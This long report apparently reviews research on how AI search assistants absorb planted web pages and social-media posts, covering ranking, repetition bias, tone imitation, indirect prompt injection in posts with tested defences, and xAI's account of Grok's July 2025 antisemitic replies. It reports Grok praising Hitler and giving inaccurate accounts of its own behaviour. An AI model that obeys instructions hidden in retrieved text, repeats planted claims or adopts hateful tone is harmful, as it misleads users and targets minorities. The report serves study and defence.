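| Low | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of these factors and express them as odds ratios. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% success rate has odds of 1 and a 75% success rate has odds of 3. Each ratio compares one condition with the average of all conditions of the same kind. High visibility had an odds ratio of 17.5 and medium visibility 3.43, so visibility, meaning the website's age and standing, was the strongest influence the researchers found.

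Breaking news had the highest odds ratio of the five types of data void, at 3.57, and problematic queries had the lowest, at 0.29. The odds of the planted content appearing were about twelve times as high for breaking news as for problematic queries. Without statistical adjustment, the content appeared in 44 of the 90 responses about breaking news (49%) and 19 of the 99 about problematic queries (19%). The researchers suggest that recency and a real event helped the breaking-news pages, and that loaded questions made the assistants more cautious, but they can't confirm either explanation from their data. The breaking-news estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 8.2) because it depends on only ten topics.

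"Breaking" also needs qualifying, because the events were mostly trade fairs and conferences, and the pages had been online for more than three weeks when the researchers collected the answers. People weren't searching urgently, and the colour of aircraft had no other coverage. The one topic attached to heavily covered news, an absurd claim about a nail company linked to the Epstein files, succeeded in only one of nine responses. One topic isn't enough to draw a conclusion, but the result fits the idea that planted content does worse when a lot of other material is available.

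Page-writing tactics meant to attract AI assistants had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out effects as large as a doubling or halving of the odds. They also found no reliable overall difference between the assistants, because Gemini's high rate for established websites offset its low rate for new ones. Some topics did far better than others, even among pages with the same visibility and the same type of void. For example, two pages on the established website revived outdated terms. The page about "heart balm actions", an old name for lawsuits over emotional harm, appeared in seven of nine responses, while the page about phones sending files by infrared appeared in none.

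#### Warnings, tone and requests for newer discussions

The planted content appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. Scepticism had a clearer effect on warnings. When an assistant cited or used the planted page, it added a caution, such as "unverified", in 41% of responses to sceptical questions but only 16% to neutral ones.

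Overall, 40 of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page (26.8%) included a warning. The main result of 31% includes answers that cited the page but expressed doubt about it, as well as the seven that only listed a link. Planted content appeared without any warning in 109 responses, or 22% of the total.

The researchers also extended the neutral questions with a sentence that called the topic emerging and asked the assistant to prioritise "newer discussions". Successes rose from 18 to 21 out of 56 on Gemini and from 18 to 20 on Sonar Pro, and stayed at 16 on ChatGPT. Five more successes in 168 responses are too few to show that the request made a difference. Adding two phrases from the planted page to the question raised the total more, from 52 to 65. Repeating more of a propagandist's vocabulary gives the search more to match, even if the user is trying to check the story.

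### From web pages to posts

Guerra and colleagues did not test posts, so their results can be applied to a social network only by inference. Some features of a feed should make planted content more successful than it was in the experiment, and others less.

The clearest advantage of posts over web pages is how quickly they become searchable. All the low-visibility pages failed, most likely because search engines had not found them, and Google took up to two days to index even the pages on the established website. In *Earlybird*, Busch, Gade and colleagues (2012), who built Twitter's search engine, report that tweets were usually searchable within ten seconds of publication. Twitter later reported a delay of one second in *Reducing search indexing latency to one second* (2020). A new account's post can therefore get past the barrier that probably stopped the low-visibility pages, although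 it still has to rank well.

Twitter also built its index to favour new posts. Busch and colleagues explain that time of publication was the dominant signal in ranking tweets, but plays only a minor role in ordinary web search. The program reads the newest matching tweets first and, in the 2020 version, stops after examining a set number of matches. On a busy topic, this could exclude a careful post from the previous day before the system has compared its quality with that of newer posts. X may have changed this system since 2020.

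Twitter sped up indexing by no longer waiting for details that take a few seconds to arrive, such as the full address behind a shortened link, which is a useful signal for ranking. A tweet now enters the index at once, and the missing details are added later. So a post can be searchable for a few seconds before the system has the full address of its link. This should rarely matter to a person, but an assistant that searches during those seconds could pick up the post.

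Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what it costs to get fake accounts verified on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* that the lowest price was 8 cents, though the price on X may be higher. But the success of the high-visibility pages suggests that a cheap new account is a poor substitute for an old one with a good reputation. An attacker can easily buy a hundred accounts that few people follow, but an account that thousands of people have followed for years takes longer to build and is harder to replace after a suspension.

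Platforms also remove some of the fake accounts and engagement that people buy. In a test described in PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, X removed 82% of the fake accounts, more than any other platform listed, while TikTok removed 4%. After four weeks, X had removed 57% of the purchased engagement, Facebook 21% and Bluesky none. Four weeks is a reasonable time for cleaning up a slow campaign around an invented slogan, but it is too late to help someone who asks a chatbot about a shooting an hour after it happens.

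#### Engagement as a signal of quality

A post publicly shows how many likes and reposts it has, which a web page usually doesn't. These counts could hinder planted content, because a search sorted by Top, or one with a minimum number of likes, would probably pass over a post that everybody ignored. They could also help it, because people share plenty of false material of their own accord.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) compared tweets that linked to sources of low and high credibility and had received the same total engagement. The low-credibility tweets had more retweets, fewer replies and about the same number of likes. Replies made up 33.0% of their engagement, against 46.4% for the high-credibility tweets. A ranking that gives a lot of weight to reposts would therefore tend to favour the less credible of two equally popular tweets, while rewarding replies would tend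 to favour the more credible one. Credible tweets drew more engagement in total, so engagement is of some use as a signal, but like counts are almost no help in judging which of two similar tweets to believe. The study classified tweets by the sites they linked to, so its findings may not apply to the many extremist posts that contain no links.

Searches run by an assistant may lack another safeguard. When fake accounts tried to drown out election protests on Twitter, its relevance ranking kept out bot tweets partly by using connections between the searcher and the author. The settings SpaceXSI offers developers for its X search cover accounts, dates, images and videos, but not whom the user follows. If the search runs without that information, it can't rank a post lower because the user has no connection to its author.

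#### Harmful claims and the number of sources

The 31% is probably too high an estimate for openly hateful posts, because the invented claims were harmless. Developers train models to refuse or challenge hatred, and many websites rebut well-known extremist claims such as Holocaust denial in detail. This reasoning applies less to a plausible false claim about a suspect's religion, which contains no slur and has no rebuttal yet.

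The 31% figure may be too low in another respect, because the experiment allowed the attacker only one page per topic. Guerra and colleagues call it a lower bound for this reason and point out that several pages could appear to confirm each other. On a social network, an attacker could publish ten posts with little more effort than one.

A single bad post also has more influence when an answer draws on few other sources. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with chatbots, most conversations with Grok cited fewer than five sources. Most with Perplexity cited between one and 20, and a substantial number cited 30 to 60. Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, its next most frequent source, 12,507 times. Perplexity's most frequent source was Wikipedia, followed by Reddit. These figures count only citations, and a model may read posts that it never cites.

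These differences suggest that planted posts are most likely to be selected in the first hour of an event or on a rarely used term, because fast indexing helps and there is almost no competing material. On a busy topic sorted by popularity, a new account with no followers may do no better than the low-visibility pages did. Both claims are predictions, since nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with posts.

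### Ranking six posts

Speed gets a post into the index, but ranking decides whether the model reads it. SpaceXSI does not publish its formula. A simplified rule shows how relevance and age can interact:

**Score = relevance × 2^(−age ÷ half-life) × source weight**

Relevance measures how well a post matches the query, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle term measures freshness. It equals 1 for a brand-new post and halves with every half-life, so with a half-life of one hour it is 1/2 after an hour and 1/4 after two. The source weight lets the system favour some accounts over others. Setting every weight to 1 treats all accounts alike.

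Suppose a bomb has gone off at a railway station and a user asks who did it. Half an hour ago, five accounts posted the same text blaming a religious minority. Their posts have a relevance score of 0.9 because they contain the words people use when they ask. The police published a statement two hours ago, but it scores 0.6 because it refers to "an incident" and says officers have not identified a suspect. All the numbers in this example are invented.

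| Half-life | Each of the five copied posts | Police statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.9 × 2^(−0.5) = 0.636 | 0.6 × 2^(−2) = 0.150 |
| 24 hours | 0.9 × 2^(−0.5/24) = 0.887 | 0.6 × 2^(−2/24) = 0.566 |

With a half-life of one hour, each copy scores more than four times as much as the police statement. A half-life of 24 hours, which lets posts lose their value more slowly, narrows the gap considerably, but the police statement still ranks last. No half-life could put it first, because the copies are both newer and more relevant. If the system ignored age altogether, each copy would score 0.9 and the police statement 0.6.

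Slower decay does help an older source that matches the query better. If the police had used the same words as the public, giving their statement a relevance of 0.95, it would still rank lower with a one-hour half-life, scoring 0.238 against 0.636. With a 24-hour half-life it would rank slightly higher, scoring 0.897 against 0.887. The order changes at a half-life of about 19 hours. Officials who want an assistant to find their statement therefore have some reason to use the words that people will search for.

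The rule scores each post separately and doesn't check for copies, so the five copied posts take the first five places. If the model reads only five posts, it misses the police statement. Reading ten would include the statement, but only because the example has just six posts. After a real bombing there would be thousands, and the statement would have to rank above nearly all of them to be included.

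#### Adding freshness instead of multiplying

Real systems use rules of this kind. In *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare the same product of relevance and freshness, without the source weight, to a weighted sum. In their illustration with a half-life of 30, the item most similar to the query, with a similarity of 0.97 and an age of 55, ranks third out of ten under the sum but ninth under the product, where its age reduces the whole score. The product suits questions where outdated material is useless, while the sum is better when a strong old match should still be considered.

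*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes a system that adds the two scores, weighting relevance at 0.7 and freshness at 0.3, with a default freshness half-life of 14 days. For the bombing, these settings give each copied post a score of 0.930 and the police statement 0.719. An hour and a half barely changes a freshness score with a 14-day half-life, so nearly all of the gap comes from relevance. Any rule that rewards only relevance and freshness will rank the copies first.

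Many systems rank in two stages. They first collect candidates by similarity alone, then sort them with the date taken into account. Wei and colleagues point out that the second stage cannot recover anything the first missed. A police statement in formal language could therefore be lost in the first stage, whatever half-life the second stage uses.

### Dates, popularity and repetition

Some systems also use a language model to rank the candidates, and these models have biases. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added false dates to the passages without changing the text, from 1926 for the first-ranked passage, 1927 for the second, and so on to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank them again.

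Every model moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. On average, the top ten became between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. The average effect is small relative to the range of dates. The first ten passages were dated 1926 to 1935 and the last ten 2016 to 2025, so a model that ranked only by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. In a second test, four models chose between two passages that human judges considered equally relevant. When Fang and colleagues dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, the models changed their choice in up to a quarter of cases.

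The larger models were less sensitive to dates, and none of the seven is newer than 2024, so current models may do better. The study also compared dates that were years apart, so it doesn't establish whether a model would prefer a post from five minutes ago to one from two hours ago. A model would have better reason to do so during breaking news, however.

Once the posts are in the context, the model also has to choose between sources that contradict each other. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this by giving 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and each was attributed to a made-up source. The models tended to prefer government bodies to newspapers, and either of these to social media users or named individuals. Between two social media accounts, they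 preferred the one with more followers.

That order would favour the police, but repetition overturned it. When two social media accounts each supplied the same table, all the models preferred their version to the government's. They did so even when a single account supplied the table twice, which added no evidence. When Schuster and colleagues showed the table once and named both accounts above it, the models still preferred the government's version. So the models were reacting mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of accounts behind it.

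The five copied posts repeat the same text in this way. If all six posts reached the model, its preference for official sources might not be enough to make it favor the police statement. The experiment used tables and multiple-choice questions, with two equally plausible facts and no hatred in either, so a model writing a full answer about a bombing could behave differently. A model might also detect that the five posts are identical and treat them as suspect, but the models in the study gave more weight to a table that appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same account.

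## How retrieved posts change the reply

Once a hostile post is in the context, it can influence the reply just as the user's question does, but a model doesn't use everything it reads. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI search products with 100 sets of keywords taken from phishing sites and other malicious websites. Grok and ChatGPT Search found the most malicious addresses, on average 3.6 and 3.0 per query, but Grok cited at least one such site without a warning in 41 of its 100 answers, and ChatGPT Search in only 12. The tests took place around the beginning of 2025 and the products have changed since, but the gap suggests that the reply depends a good deal on what happens after the search.

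### False claims repeated as fact

Search gives a model recent text to answer from, but it also lets a false post displace something the model had learned correctly.

Researchers first studied this with fixed document collections. PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, planted texts in a collection that a model searched. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved text.) The attack is mainly of historical interest here, because an attacker on a social network can simply post without first getting into a collection.

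*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test with real posts. The test used 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, about half of them true according to PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit posts on the same subjects. Eight models judged each claim with no posts, with the best-matching post, and with the five best matches. The prompts included a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. All eight models were still less accurate with posts than without. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with one post and 68.6% with five. With five posts, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.8%, while that of OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed.

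When the researchers supplied only misleading posts, every model did worse than chance. This is partly a result of the study's design, because they labelled a post misleading if it had caused GPT-4 to answer incorrectly. However, the effect wasn't limited to models from GPT-4's developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 36%, lower than the 46% of GPT-4o, which is in the same family as GPT-4.

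The misleading posts rarely contained outright falsehoods. In one example, a model treated a user's doubts about a claim as evidence against it. In another, it used a post about the start of the Covid pandemic to judge a claim about 2010. Four people who judged a sample of 64 claims handled the same material better, but four is too few for a firm comparison.

The experiment is good evidence that reading ordinary social media posts could make models of 2024 and early 2025 less accurate. It is weaker evidence about breaking news. The models may have learned about many of these old claims in training, but a model's training data contains nothing about a shooting that happened this morning. The model therefore starts without a correct answer and has nothing to check a false post against.

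A source's claims about itself can be just as effective. Luo and colleagues built a website about a fictional subject and, about three weeks later, an imitation labelled as the official site, with a warning not to trust the original. They asked Perplexity about the subject, and with all eight models they tried, it identified the imitation as authentic and attached warnings to the original. The test covered only one pair of sites on one search product, but an account presented as the official voice of a police force or a victims' group would be making the same kind of claim.

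### Copies counted as confirmation

A model that reads three matching posts often has no way to tell whether they are independent reports or copies of one report. Three independent reports are better evidence than one, but copies of the same report add no further evidence. Repetition in the context also makes the repeated words more likely to appear in the reply.

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn models' preference for government sources, but in their test a second source always contradicted the repeated one. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested copies that no other source contradicted. They showed four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Because the people didn't exist, the models had almost no information about them except the reports. Without a report,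 no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three different wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of false claims that each model accepted. The two small models usually rejected a false claim, but usually accepted it when they saw three copies. Llama 3.2 reacted only when the copies came from different outlets, while phi4 reacted to both repetition and the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so repetition could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but the model accepted every claim that appeared in three different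 wordings. Attackers may therefore do better against a stronger model by rewording each post than by copying and pasting it. Rewording would also make the posts harder for duplicate-removal software to find.

More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, though it stayed at 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five copies, the number in the station bombing example, produced rates between 55% and 100%. The effect did not depend on forcing a choice between true and false. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it still accepted 96% of the claims after three copies, up from 33% after one report.

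The models' existing knowledge protected them considerably. Three copies of a false claim that contradicted well-known facts raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. By the same reasoning, ten posts denying the Holocaust should influence a reply less than three posts naming the wrong suspect in an attack.

The effects on the small models are large and the comparison is well controlled, but neither small model is as capable as the models behind the main commercial assistants. All four models also gave one-word verdicts instead of writing answers. The evidence best supports the general point that a model can become more likely to accept a claim when several posts agree on it, even if those posts add no evidence.

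### Imitation of tone and vocabulary

A model learns in training to predict text that fits what came before, which usually means text in a similar style. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models continue everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and compared their replies with the original human ones. They measured length, use of small words such as pronouns and articles, repeated names, and how many words were new. On each measure, the models' replies resembled the previous turn more than a random line did in at least 81% of comparisons. In 79% of comparisons, the models also reused more of the previous speaker's words than the original human reply did.

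Models trained to follow instructions, the kind used in chatbots, generally imitated less than models without that training. Names were an exception, which the instruction-trained models repeated more often than people did. That could matter for extremist vocabulary, which includes many labels for people and groups. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found a similar pattern in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, where the model adapted to its users' style more than they adapted to its own.

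None of this involved hateful text. The most relevant experiment on hostility is in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which simulated online discussions where agents running on GPT-4o mini replied to a person's post and to one another. The first agent had instructions to be hostile in one version of each discussion and constructive in the other, while the later agents had the same neutral instructions in both. Across 200 pairs of discussions, an automatic classifier rated the later agents' replies as more toxic when the first reply was hostile.

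In some simulations, the later agents read a running summary and the message they were answering instead of the whole thread. Summaries of hostile threads often passed the toxicity check, with phrases such as "the discussion has become heated", but the replies that followed were still more toxic than those in the matching neutral threads. Cleaning the text before summarising it reduced the effect substantially, but cleaning only the finished summary could leave the hostile framing in place. An assistant that follows a story for weeks and keeps notes could have the same problem.

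Instructions can make imitation much stronger. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had models reply to political tweets in the role of 1,186 real users of X. Some prompts gave only the user's political leaning, while others included the user's profile and a sample of past tweets. DeepSeek's replies for Republican-leaning users matched that leaning 45% of the time when the prompt gave only the leaning, and about 95% of the time when it included the tweets. But its replies for neutral users also became much more partisan, and across the models, more context led to more toxic language. The models were told to imitate someone, so the experiment doesn't measure what an assistant does by default. Some operators do give such instructions, though. xAI partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on an instruction to reflect the tone of the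 post it was answering.

Coded vocabulary may affect a reply even when it contains no insult. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked three Claude models to choose 20 guests for a dinner party after showing them five unrelated examples with numbers as answers. Some sets of numbers were extremist codes, such as 88 for "Heil Hitler". After seeing these codes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dark or authoritarian figures, and in a few of 100 trials it listed only Nazi leaders. Opus 4.6 shifted less, and Haiku 4.5 did not shift at all. Lucky numbers also made Sonnet's lists somewhat darker, so the extremist meaning cannot explain the whole change. The numbers were also presented as example answers to follow, which gives them more influence than a retrieved post is likely to have.

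Together, these experiments make it very likely that models imitate ordinary style and fairly likely that they pick up hostility from a thread. None of them measured how often a commercial assistant adopts an extremist movement's language from posts it has searched for.

### Missing warning signs

Someone who reads a post on X can see who wrote it and when, how many people follow the account, and what others have replied. These details are often more useful than the wording for judging whether to trust the post. A confident statement about a bomber's religion looks less credible when it comes from a week-old account with a slogan for a name. Someone using an assistant sees these details only if the reply includes them or they open the cited post.

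Citations help, but answers often cite a bad source as if it were a normal one. Of the 700 answers that Luo and colleagues collected from the seven products, 237 cited at least one malicious site, and 169 of those (71%) did so without warning the user or pointing to the legitimate site. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* found about the same share without a warning for planted web pages. The two teams used different material and different products, which makes the similar figures more convincing. Neither team measured whether users were deceived.

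Rewriting can also remove wording that helps readers judge a post. A Reddit user who writes "I doubt it" is stating an opinion, but a model may turn that into a flat statement that the claim is false. Insults also help readers because they reveal the writer's attitude. In Wang and colleagues' example, the summary dropped the insults but kept the confrontational account of the dispute. A polite version of a hateful post may mislead more people than the original, since many readers would have stopped reading at the first slur.

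### Instructions hidden in posts

A post can also contain an instruction addressed to the assistant. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in material the model reads instead of typing it into the chat. It can work because the model receives the retrieved posts and the chat as one long text. Training teaches the model to give some parts of that text priority, but it can still treat a sentence in a post as a command.

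Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a test collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media. About half contained material invisible to an ordinary reader. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt told the models not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, but without further defences the models followed 24.9% of those instructions. The rate ranged from 9.6% to 34.0%, depending on how the instruction was embedded.

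Removing invisible page elements reduced the average share of instructions the models followed to 13.1%, and cleaning up unusual characters reduced it to 21.3%. Guo and Wei then combined both measures with a rule that every sentence in the answer must cite a retrieved passage, or the model has to write it again. With all three, the share fell to 4.7%. On 2,350 real blogs, forums and documentation pages, instructions adapted to get around the defences succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 28.9% without defences.

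Cleaning the text added only about 3% to the response time and reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only around two percentage points. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in plain view, which cleaning would not remove. In another fifth, the user had asked for something similar to the hidden instruction, so following it looked like answering the question.

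This effect is the best measured of the five and has the clearest defences. The exact rates probably don't apply to today's assistants, because the four models are old and a short post has fewer places to hide instructions than a web page. But at a failure rate of 5%, an assistant that answers thousands of questions an hour could still obey many hidden instructions.

### Why ordinary extremist prose is harder to catch

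A hidden instruction differs from the text around it in that it tells a machine to do something the user didn't ask for, and it may use invisible formatting. It may also leave traces in the model's internal states. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found signs of embedded instructions there in several models, though more clearly in some than in others.

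A post that blames a minority for a bombing has none of these features. It is visible and on topic, and it contains no command. Stripping out everything invisible leaves the post unchanged. Guo and Wei's citation rule doesn't stop it either, because a model can cite the post accurately while repeating a false claim from it.

Filters that look for hateful words catch only some extremist material. They miss politely worded posts and new code words, and they can flag a journalist who quotes a slogan to explain it. To tell the journalist from the extremist, a filter has to understand what the whole post says about the slogan. Even a careful human moderator may not know that a claim about a suspect is false until the police announce the facts.

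Stricter filters also remove more harmless material. Luo and colleagues built a defence that combined a language model with a detector for malicious web addresses. It dealt with about 83% of the high-risk answers but wrongly labelled 34% of harmless addresses as malicious. A filter for extremist prose would lack the technical clues that phishing sites leave, such as a strange address. It would wrongly remove posts by people discussing politics, religion and their own experience of hatred.

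### Marking posts as quotations

One defence at this stage is to mark each post as quoted material before the model reads it. The software puts a boundary around the post, adds the author and date, and labels the text inside as someone else's statement. This should make the model less likely to follow instructions in the post, and more likely to write "an account created this week claims" instead of stating the claim as fact.

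Guo and Wei's 24.9% shows that telling a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text isn't enough on its own. For false claims, the nearest evidence comes from Metales and colleagues, who added information about where the copied reports came from. One version included a note that all the reports were reprints of a single news agency story. Another included a table of each report's outlet and original source, without telling the model what to conclude.

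| Model | Three copies, no label | With the note | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 (14B) | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The labels made almost no difference to phi4 and a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so giving a model the details of each source, and not just a general caution, may help.

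Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is less impressive than it looks because, with the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It had accepted most of the false ones after a single unlabelled report. It treated the note as a reason for distrust, when it should have given the three copies the same weight as one report. An assistant that did this would repeat fewer rumours, but it might also dismiss a police statement that dozens of accounts had copied.

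In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, all 13 models preferred information from a named source to information with no source, even when the name was an invented social media account. Attaching author names to only some posts could therefore make those posts more persuasive. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original preference for official sources.

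Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences between sources. They tested it on the same kind of invented tables as before, so it is unclear how well the training would work on a feed full of slang, jokes and reposts.

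Dates could prevent mistakes like the one in which a model used a post about the pandemic to judge a claim about 2010. They could also give new posts an advantage, since Fang and colleagues found that models rank passages with recent dates higher. In the first hour after an attack, every post about it is new and most come from strangers, so the author and date may only allow the model to report that an unverified account made the claim 20 minutes ago.

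## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic stereotypes in public replies on X, until xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. xAI later said that Grok had followed the tone of hateful posts in the threads where people tagged it. If so, this is the best-known case of contamination in a commercial assistant. But most of the evidence comes from xAI, and its explanation fits some of the replies better than others.

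### From announcement to shutdown

In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

xAI then made two changes to Grok's instructions, which are easy to confuse because both concern political correctness. The first was public. xAI had been publishing the bot's system prompt since May, and over the holiday weekend it added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another new line told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*,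 a report by NPR, dates this change to Sunday 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, gives Monday.

Outsiders could not see the second change, which xAI says happened at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The company noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the change. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that users could still talk to Grok in its private tab.

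### What Grok posted

The episode's best-known thread began with a screenshot of a woman in a video. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok identified the woman in the screenshot as Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children. According to CBS News, it then added "and that surname? Every damn time", a phrase antisemites use when someone they dislike has a Jewish name. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok claimed that people with such surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism.

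Grok probably also misidentified the woman. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the account that Grok tagged seemed to have no connection with her. The reply's apparent factual error and its antisemitic vocabulary may have had different causes.

Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with extremists, drew attention to Grok's behaviour with an approving post. A user replying to the post asked which 20th-century figure was best suited to "deal with this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok named Hitler. When asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described the measures of the Holocaust approvingly. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the Wolfenstein video games. Neo-Nazi accounts got Grok to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

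xAI has not published a count of the hateful replies, and it deleted many of them. What remains is mostly screenshots, which people shared because the replies were shocking. They are good evidence of the worst things Grok wrote but not of how often it wrote them.

### xAI's explanation

xAI published its explanation on Grok's X account on 12 July, as a series of posts with an apology. A copy on Google Sites preserves the technical details, and Willison (2025) and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quote the central passages in the same words.

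xAI said the fault was in software "upstream" of the bot and was unrelated to the language model. An update to that software added retired instructions to the model's input. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Others required Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for speaking one's mind regardless of who objects), to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media, and to give no links or citations.

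xAI then ran what engineers call ablations. In an ablation, someone removes one part of a system, such as a line of instructions, and checks whether the behaviour changes. xAI blamed three lines, which told Grok to:

- tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct;
- understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in the reply;
- reply like a human, keep it engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

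xAI said that together these lines made Grok put an engaging reply above its "core values" in some circumstances, and reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". xAI singled out the line about tone and context, which it said made Grok prioritize following the earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

The exchange under Torba's post fits this description. The user's question assumed that Jews were a problem, and the thread had started with a far-right figure celebrating Grok's earlier replies. Both would have been in the model's context when it answered. Models tend to imitate the style of the text they are given even without being told to, and the old instructions explicitly required it.

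#### The thread and the search

In its opening summary, xAI says that the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", which could include posts that a search returned. But in the detailed explanation, xAI mentions only posts in the same thread, which a filter on search results would not have removed. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI did blame search for a separate problem a few days later, when Grok 4 was giving its surname as Hitler.

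Search may have contributed to the July incident too, because one of the old instructions required Grok to mention any news, backstory or world event related to a post. Supplying recent news often requires a search, and on 8 July a search about the Texas floods could have returned posts about Steinberg. xAI did not include this instruction among the three it blamed, and it has not released records of what Grok searched for that day.

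#### How well the explanation holds up

The explanation is specific, and the experiments on imitation make it plausible. But xAI published no results from its ablations. It did not say how many threads it tested, or how often Grok still wrote something hateful after the company removed each line.

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the blamed sentences, about not being afraid to offend, appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. This is consistent with xAI's statement that the instructions came in through other code, but it means that anyone who relied on the published prompts on 8 July had an incomplete picture of the model's instructions.

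If xAI had retired these instructions, as the word "deprecated" implies, Grok presumably ran with them earlier. Somebody would probably have noticed if they had produced praise of Hitler then. If they hadn't, something else must have changed by July, such as the model, the public instructions or the way users treated the bot. xAI does not say in its statement when it last used the old instructions.

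Grok's explanations of its own behaviour don't help establish what went wrong, because a model produces them in the same way as the rest of its text. Around 3 PM Pacific on 8 July, Grok attributed its behaviour to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later said the model was not at fault. Grok also described the name MechaHitler as satire and the Hitler reply as a sarcastic jab at a troll.

### The public "politically incorrect" instruction

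Many people blamed the public instruction, especially after xAI deleted it on the day of the posts. It had been in force since 6 or 7 July, so Grok's replies from before the code change at 11 PM on the 7th could help identify the cause. If any of those replies were antisemitic, the code change cannot have caused them.

The examples that Quiroz-Gutierrez collected from users were partisan. In one, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. These examples suggest that the public instruction moved Grok to the right without making it praise Hitler, but they are too few to rule out antisemitic replies that the article didn't mention.

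The New York Times ran a better test, asking Grok 41 political questions through its API, the connection that developers use, with system prompts that xAI had published at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. A business version of Grok that runs without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

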